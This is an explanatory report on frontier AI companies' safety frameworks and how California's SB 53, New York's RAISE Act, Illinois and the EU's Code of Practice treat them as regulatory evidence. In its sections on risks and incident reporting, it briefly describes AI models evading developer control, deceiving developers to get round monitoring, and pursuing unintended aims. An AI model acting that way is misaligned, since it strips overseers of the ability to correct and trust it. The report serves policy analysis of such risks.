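# AI Companies' Safety Frameworks as Evidence for Regulators

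## What safety frameworks are and why regulators read them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will look for severe risks in its most advanced models, and what it will do if it finds them. The risks in question are large ones: a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, a model that breaks into well-defended computer networks, or a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Companies write these documents themselves and name them as they like. The main ones now in use are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day.)

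Safety frameworks started in 2023 as voluntary promises. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since based legal duties on them, so regulators have to judge a company partly by a text that the company wrote.

### From a threshold to a release decision

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The company promises that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, then it will put a certain protection in place, or stop. OpenAI's commitment on biological weapons is a simple example.

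A safety framework begins with a threshold, the level of ability or risk at which the company says it will act. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it gives a novice, someone with only basic training in a relevant field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes this wording alongside that of other companies. OpenAI measures the help against what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each new model with the one before it, every step could look small while the total kept growing.

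The next step is a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. Testers cannot stage a real attack, so they use indirect measures. They ask the model questions about dangerous biology and compare its answers with those of experts, or they run "uplift trials", which measure how much access to the model helps a novice. These tests seldom give a clear yes or no. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes several companies that released models in 2025 with extra protections because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. So companies often treat the "if" condition as met when they cannot show that a model falls below the threshold.

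The framework then describes safeguards, the measures meant to reduce the risk. A user might get harmful help simply by asking, so the company trains the model to refuse and monitors how people use it. A thief might also copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it without the protections, so the company needs strong security too. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives a worked example in which a company that cannot prevent misuse by users should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is strong enough.

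The release decision comes last. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. Some risk, usually called residual risk, will remain, so the promise depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently". OpenAI makes that judgment, and it also wrote the threshold and runs the tests. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before a release.

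OpenAI has a higher threshold, "Critical", at which safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in a coming model named Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September after more tests, reports that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level.

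### What else a framework contains

If-then commitments are the core of a safety framework, but it also has to cover who checks the work, when tests happen and how the document may change. METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and found nine common parts.

| Part | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The abilities that would call for new protections | 9 |
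| Security of model weights | How it will prevent theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of a model in service | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold a model back | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How testers will draw out everything the model can do, so that a weak test does not pass a strong model | 7 |
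| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the work, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, but a third of them state no condition under which they would stop development. A regulator who knows only that a company has a framework therefore does not know whether the company has committed to stopping development under some condition.

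A safety framework is a plan that applies to every model a company builds while the plan is in force. It is easy to confuse with a system card (some companies say "model card"), which is a report on one model. Companies publish system cards far more often than frameworks, releasing each one with its model and including the test results, known limitations and safeguards. A regulator reads OpenAI's framework to learn what OpenAI would count as dangerous, and the system card to learn what OpenAI found when it tested a particular model. Without the framework, the regulator would have no threshold set in advance to compare those results with.

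### How the documents came about

Companies began making promises about AI safety shortly before they had frameworks. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to protect unreleased model weights, to report publicly what their systems could and could not do, and to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The text has no rule for what a company does after a bad test result.

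METR, then named ARC Evals, had been working on that missing step. It proposed that a developer state in advance which model abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point going further would be too dangerous. The proposal's five components were limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Anthropic published its version on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's own explanation, and credited ARC Evals with the idea. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, with stricter demands at each level. The company would have to pause if its models outgrew its ability to meet those demands. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

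METR, which invented the idea of safety frameworks, expected voluntary commitments to fall short of containing the risks. It proposed the frameworks as a first step that worried companies could take on their own, not as a replacement for regulation. It also saw two ways the scheme could fail. The tests might miss real dangers or raise too many false alarms to be workable, and careful companies might slow down while careless ones did not. For the second case, METR suggested letting a company continue if rivals made the danger unacceptable anyway and it had exhausted its other options, provided that it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

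OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its framework in December, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its first the following May. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable" and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below them. They also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments. That promise went some way towards making governments readers of the frameworks, with a claim to see more than the public does.

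Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of those were among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul. The other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) are not on the list.

Companies keep revising their frameworks. Google DeepMind's reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company is rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026). Some companies now also keep a separate compliance framework to satisfy a law. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for California and the EU and kept its Preparedness Framework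 as well.

### Why governments turned to them

A government that wants to limit these risks could write its own list of tests and safeguards. Most governments have been slow to do so, for two reasons.

Regulators read safety frameworks partly because the companies hold most of the knowledge about their models. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they never share much of this. Outsiders cannot easily find it out for themselves. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost no one else can afford to replicate one independently. They also note that companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

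The other reason is that rules written early may be wrong. Models improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. For example, some laws use the amount of computing power spent on training to define which models they cover. This seemed sensible when more training was the main way to make a model more capable. Developers then found that letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers also improves its results, and a threshold based only on training doesn't account for that gain.

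Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in ineffective or even harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to risk.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on how to govern the technology. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), took no position on any particular bill. Drawing on the history of consumer products and the energy industry, it argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would use the AI industry's expertise and require companies to publish what they know, but would also build independent ways to check their claims. These included outside assessors (people independent of the company who examine its models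 or records), legal protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release.

California's SB 53 followed later in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the bargain behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim. On this view, SB 53 is largely a way to produce evidence so that later laws have a firmer basis. That is a reasonable response to the dilemma, but the ignorance that makes the state rely on the companies also makes them hard to check. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

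Few people could do that checking, and they change employers. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report, has joined Anthropic, the adviser Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The writers disclose these moves, which don't refute their argument but are relevant when weighing how much trust they recommend.

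### Three questions to ask of any framework

Anyone who uses a framework as evidence has three separate things to find out:

- What did the company promise?
- Did it do so?
- Would doing so be enough?

The framework's wording can settle the first question. Answering the second requires records, test results or someone who has looked inside the company. The third is about the world, and even an honest and diligent company can get it wrong.

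Anthropic's current policy shows how far a company's own plans can differ from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. The policy lists the two in separate columns for each threshold. One threshold concerns AI that could stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend the protections it already uses against simpler weapons, such as filters that screen for dangerous requests, to a wider set of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers on them.

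The promise is fairly clear, but nobody can tell from the policy whether the filters really cover the wider set of uses. Even if an outside assessor found that they did, Anthropic could keep its promise in full and still fall short of what it says safety would take. In the industry-wide column, it also calls for a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the protections or steal the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Its own plan for this threshold includes no such commitment. Anthropic acknowledges the gap and argues that if one developer paused to build up its protections while the others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

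## What the law makes companies publish and follow

Until 2026, no American law specifically required an AI company to follow its own safety framework. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. Both states let companies decide which tests to run and how safe a model has to be, and can penalise them for breaking the rules they write. The European Union also leaves most of the drafting to companies, but its officials can read far more of what they write.

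### California's SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53 applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the full statute, defines this as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that meets this test and also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

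The computing threshold leaves out many capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above the threshold in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more were below it by less than a factor of ten. These are outside estimates, and SB 53 doesn't make companies publish the actual amount of computing, so a regulator who suspects that the law covers a particular model may struggle to prove it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

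The law also defines the risks narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere don't count.

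A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework on its website (the statute's term is "frontier AI framework") that describes how it approaches ten things:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in line with the results
- reviewing those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
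- using outside assessors
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that all of this happens
- managing the risks of its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight

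SB 53 sets no minimum for any of these items. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it uses none.

Once the company has published its framework, however, it must "implement" and "comply with" it. This is the biggest change from the voluntary system. The company must review the framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

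The framework covers all of a company's frontier models. The company must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the time it releases the model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside assessors and the other steps they took to follow the framework. Companies may put all this in a system card.

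These summaries are the public's main way to compare what a company promised with what it did, and the company decides how much detail to give. It may also redact material to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 contains no procedure for the state to demand that text.

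Under SB 53, a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the requirement applies when a model is deployed, meaning made available to someone else. But a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

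Critical safety incidents go to the same office, also in confidence. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a loss of control causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

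Deception is the only type of incident that can be reportable before any harm has happened. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the company would not have to report it. Companies have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The office will publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027.

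SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A large developer violates the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, or fails to report an incident or follow its own framework. The penalty clause doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

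Nobody routinely inspects the companies under SB 53, so the state relies heavily on employees to report problems. The law protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give monthly updates to anyone who makes one.

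### What lawmakers took out

SB 53 was a tougher bill for much of 2025, until lawmakers amended it to meet opponents' objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, set the maximum penalty at $10 million, and covered companies with $100 million in revenue. It also let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Companies would have had to publish their risk assessments for models used in-house, which they now send confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

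Other, less conspicuous changes also affect what the state can learn. Lawmakers narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause harm, added the good-faith exception, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A contractor hired to test a model may know which tests the company skipped, but can't rely on SB 53 for protection when reporting them.

In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) generally approve of SB 53, but they acknowledge that the narrower incident rules, which will reduce companies' paperwork, may also leave governments with less of the information they need to deal with future harms.

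### The European route

Under the EU's AI Act, the main duties of companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models are to evaluate the models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail in a safety and security chapter that companies can sign. Signing is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a company may show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Most of the companies concerned have signed, according to the European Commission in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

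More models fall under the European rules than under California's. CSIS puts the main European cut-off at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The AI Office, which supervises these companies for the Commission, can also add smaller models that it judges to pose a systemic risk. The European rules cover more kinds of risk too, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

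The Code requires a signatory's safety framework to be "state-of-the-art" and specifies its contents in much more detail than SB 53 does. The company must divide each risk into tiers, justify its criteria for accepting a risk, and describe the safeguards a model at each tier would need. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. SB 53 doesn't require this forecast, which could help a regulator who needs time to prepare.

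A company that signs the Code agrees to send the AI Office its full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year after releasing a model, the company must also review whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The review must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". California does not require companies to keep a written record of when they failed to follow their frameworks.

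For each model, the company also gives the AI Office a model report. The law firm Kennedys stresses in *Transparency, copyright, security* that the company must show why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, not just list the tests it ran. The public gets less, because companies commit to publishing shortened versions of the framework and model reports "as necessary", according to a summary of the Code on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. The public may therefore learn less about a model from its European documents than from its Californian transparency report.

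These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that it can fine a company solely for refusing a request for information.

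The EU AI Office needs enough staff to use these powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission has adopted rules for bringing independent experts into its model evaluations, which may help with the technical work.

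### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, but the final law is close to California's. The first version of the RAISE Act banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban and repeats most of SB 53 word for word. The maximum penalties also fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

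Some remaining differences are useful to a regulator. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A company in California may choose its own schedule for internal-use summaries, but in New York the state has to agree to the schedule.

The biggest difference is that New York is setting up a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, which the large developers will pay for. Each developer must file a statement with the office that identifies its owners and names people to answer official questions. The office can also write rules, which could, for example, require companies to send it their frameworks directly or to publish more after an incident. California gave no agency a comparable power to add reporting duties.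 But RAISE has no whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. The act has the same 72-hour limit and penalties as New York's law, and protects whistleblowers as California's does. Its framework duty starts only in January 2028, along with an annual audit by an independent outside assessor, which neither of the other states requires. The company publishes a redacted audit report and sends the same version to the state.

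| | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois | EU (companies that signed the Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions; the state may also require a copy | Public, with redactions, from 2028 | Full text to the AI Office; public summary as necessary |
| Report on each model | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries | Model report to the AI Office; public summary as necessary |
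| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summary to the new office | Confidential summary to the state emergency agency | Framework must take models in internal use into account |
| Serious incidents | Confidential report within 15 days | Confidential report within 72 hours | Confidential report within 72 hours | Report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
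| What counts as a breach | Missing document, unreported incident, false statement, or not following the framework | As in California, plus a missing ownership statement | As in New York, plus a missing audit | Failing a duty in the AI Act, or refusing a request for information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

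A federal law could still override all three state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### If a company skips a test it promised

An invented case shows how these rules would work in practice. A large developer has published a framework under these laws and signed the EU Code. The framework promises an uplift trial before every major release, in which novices attempt laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons, some with the model's help and some without. In June 2027 the company is running late, so it skips the trial and asks the model written questions about dangerous biology instead. It then releases the model, and nobody is harmed.

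California's attorney general starts with the two documents anyone can read, the framework and the system card. The card summarises the written questions and doesn't mention a trial. A careful reader might notice the gap, but it proves little, because the law requires only summaries and the company may have redacted part of them. The Office of Emergency Services has received no report, because skipping a test isn't a critical safety incident. The confidential summaries it receives cover risks from the company's own use of its models, and the company has no obvious reason to mention the trial there.

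The attorney general therefore needs the company's test records. SB 53 does not give the state power to demand them, so the attorney general would have to use powers under other laws, or sue and seek the records in court. An employee might also come forward, which is probably the most likely way for the state to find out in a case like this one.

With these records, the case is fairly simple. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to prove that the framework promised the trial for this model and that the company didn't run it, but not that the model was dangerous. The good-faith exception doesn't apply because it covers statements, not failures to follow the framework. If the system card also claimed that the company had run every test in its framework, that false claim would be a second violation, although the company could argue that it reasonably believed the claim. The penalties for both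 violations would total at most $2 million.

The company might also argue that it had dropped the trial from its framework before the release. It has 30 days to publish a change, so the promise could still have been on its website on release day. SB 53 isn't clear on whether a company can rely on a change it hasn't yet published.

In New York the attorney general would have to prove the same things. The new office would have a named person at the company to question, and by then it might have issued rules requiring more information, but the act itself doesn't oblige the company to hand over its test records. Illinois couldn't penalise the broken promise in June 2027, because its framework duty wouldn't take effect for another six months. If the company broke the same promise in 2028, an auditor with access to the unredacted files would have to report any material departure from the law's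 requirements, which include following the framework.

The AI Office is much more likely to notice on its own if a company promises a trial in its framework but relies on written questions instead. It would have both the full framework and a model report in which the company had to justify the risk it was taking, so the mismatch ought to stand out. The Commission could demand the records, fine the company if it refused, and test the model itself.

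The European Commission would have a harder case to prove than California. The Code is voluntary, and breaking a promise made under it isn't automatically a breach of the AI Act. The Commission would have to show at least that the company had failed to evaluate the model properly or to reduce its risks, as the Act requires. The company could reply that the trial it ran on its previous model was still good evidence. Samwald and colleagues allow for this, since a signatory needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The dispute would then be about whether the new model was similar enough to the old one, which is a scientific question with no agreed answer.

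### Should companies write their own rules?

Defenders of this arrangement mostly argue that too little is known about testing these models to fix the methods in law. If California had written a particular biology test into law in 2025, companies might still be running it long after researchers had found a better one. Singer and Phillips-Robins prefer a flexible law whose requirements companies "can fill in as they establish best practices". They see the resulting disclosures as evidence that other states, and perhaps Congress, can build on. Singer was a lead writer of the California report that SB 53 draws on, so he is partly defending his own advice. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report that Dean Ball contributed to, defends SB 53 on similar grounds.

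A supporter of tougher rules could also reasonably accept California's SB 53 as the best law politically achievable. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included mandatory audits and a state board, and signed SB 53, which has neither.

Critics reply that a company's description of its own plans is weak protection against a catastrophe. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance. It rates the law "partial" on security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" on five others including safety and accountability, and "absent" on data stewardship and explainability. It concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Some of the low marks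 are for matters outside the law's purpose, such as protecting intellectual property in training data. The conclusion also goes too far, because companies must publish results as well as plans and can be penalized for not following the plans. But the analysis is right that SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit or ban the release of a dangerous model.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a more precise objection in a paper against using SB 53 as the model for a federal law. It argues that SB 53 lets a company write, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it doesn't think they are important. The Assembly committee's phrase "whether and how" supports that reading. The group adds that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework, and that a company which discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already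 in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The group considers New York's bill the better model because it required reasonable safeguards, but New York has since removed that requirement.

The two sides are closer on verification than they look. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the California report's own warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", and *Trust but Verify* also calls for the state to be able to check what companies tell it. They disagree more about whether the law should set a minimum standard now. A minimum written too early might require the wrong tests, but without one, the law puts the most pressure on the companies that promise the most. The developer in the invented case broke California law because its framework named a specific trial. A rival whose framework promised only "appropriate testing" could have skipped the same trial, released an equally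 dangerous model, and had a good argument that it had complied.

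## What the wording of a framework tells a regulator

Because a company's legal exposure depends so much on the wording of its safety framework, a regulator has to start by reading it. The frameworks are public, so anyone can compare them without the companies' cooperation, and reading them is enough to settle some questions.

### What a careful reader can learn

A regulator can most easily find which risks a company tracks. When METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025, Google DeepMind tracked five: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Meta tracked only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a regulator worried about loss of control could see that Meta had promised nothing about it.

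Most of the companies don't explain why they left certain risks out of their frameworks, but some do. Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded radiological and nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, on the grounds that studies of these dangers lack clear theories of how the harm would happen. A regulator who disagrees can at least dispute that reason.

Thresholds need more careful reading because companies use the same labels for different things. A model that made it much easier for an unskilled person to build a known biological weapon would reach Microsoft's top level, "Critical". The same ability would put a model only at "High" under OpenAI's framework, one level below "Critical". The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, while Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Meta's threshold therefore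 moves, because once a rival releases a model that can help with the same attack, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely.

A framework may also show who decides. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, assigns oversight of its framework to a board of four named officers, including its general counsel. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so a regulator would have to ask the company who is responsible.

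A regulator can also compare frameworks to see what a company has chosen not to promise. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to testing every three months, or sooner if a model's performance increases sixfold. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Amazon spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses. A regulator can cite Naver's framework if a larger developer claims that nobody could commit to a fixed testing schedule.

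### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each of the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. They published every score with the passages it is based on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers who disagree with a score can identify the specific passage or reasoning they dispute.

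The possible scores are 0% (the company doesn't mention the matter), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than loose ones such as "we may consider". The criteria have different weights and fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Highest company score | Best of all companies combined |
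|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding risks and working out how they could lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting an acceptable level of risk, and thresholds to match | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
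| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, well ahead of G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

The last column addresses the complaint that the standard is impossible to meet. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined them. A developer that copied all of these published best practices would score 54%, three times the median. (The study's summary gives 51% because it uses a lower figure for risk analysis than the detailed results do.) For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from outside the five leading developers. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies. Companies far from the frontier may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because they don't expect to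 have to act on them soon.

The gap between the median and the combined best is widest in governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants worked out long ago how to run a risk committee or an internal audit, and an AI company could adopt these practices now. In risk analysis, even the combined best reaches only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. A regulator could therefore reasonably press companies much harder on governance than on risk analysis.

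### How one criterion works

One of the 65 criteria is whether the company has defined its "risk tolerance", the most risk it is willing to accept, at least in words and for every type of risk it covers. A description of the outcome the company means to prevent can be enough, and so can an amount of economic damage or a number of deaths.

Meta scored highest, with 75%, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it means to prevent in each area, including widespread economic damage from long-form fraud and scams at scale. xAI got 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10%. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those words, and it declines to set acceptance criteria for misalignment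 because it considers its misalignment thresholds exploratory.

These judgments look fair, but they show that a small difference in the totals means little. This criterion makes up about 2.3% of the overall score, so Meta's lead over Google DeepMind on it is worth about 1.5 points, while the two companies' totals are only about one point apart. If the scorers had rated Google DeepMind's phrase slightly higher, the two might have swapped places. The wide gap between Anthropic and Cohere would remain after many such changes.

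### What the frameworks leave out

Meta's 75% was for describing the harm. No company did well on the harder question of how high a probability of harm it would accept. SaferAI's example of a full answer is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. All twelve companies scored 0% for stating a tolerance like this, with numbers for both the harm and its probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes fairly close to quantifying the harm, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a one in a million chance of causing that, or one in a hundred. Across all the criteria on risk tolerance, no company reached 25%.

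The companies also prepare almost entirely for dangers they have already named. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for a process to discover unknown kinds of risk before release, and the other three scored 10% or less. Such a process could mean giving testers time to explore a model freely, instead of only checking whether it helps with weapons or hacking. Researchers have published methods for this, and an early version of OpenAI's framework set up a team to look for new categories of risk. Meta does better after release, when it holds workshops to identify new threats and says it may add new areas of risk.

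Companies also hedge many of their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found words such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to most of the important decisions, including whether to pause. xAI, for instance, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Other companies promise to develop safeguards later instead of describing them now. Outsiders can't assess a safeguard that a company hasn't described, so they have to wait until the dangerous model exists to find out whether the company was ready for it.

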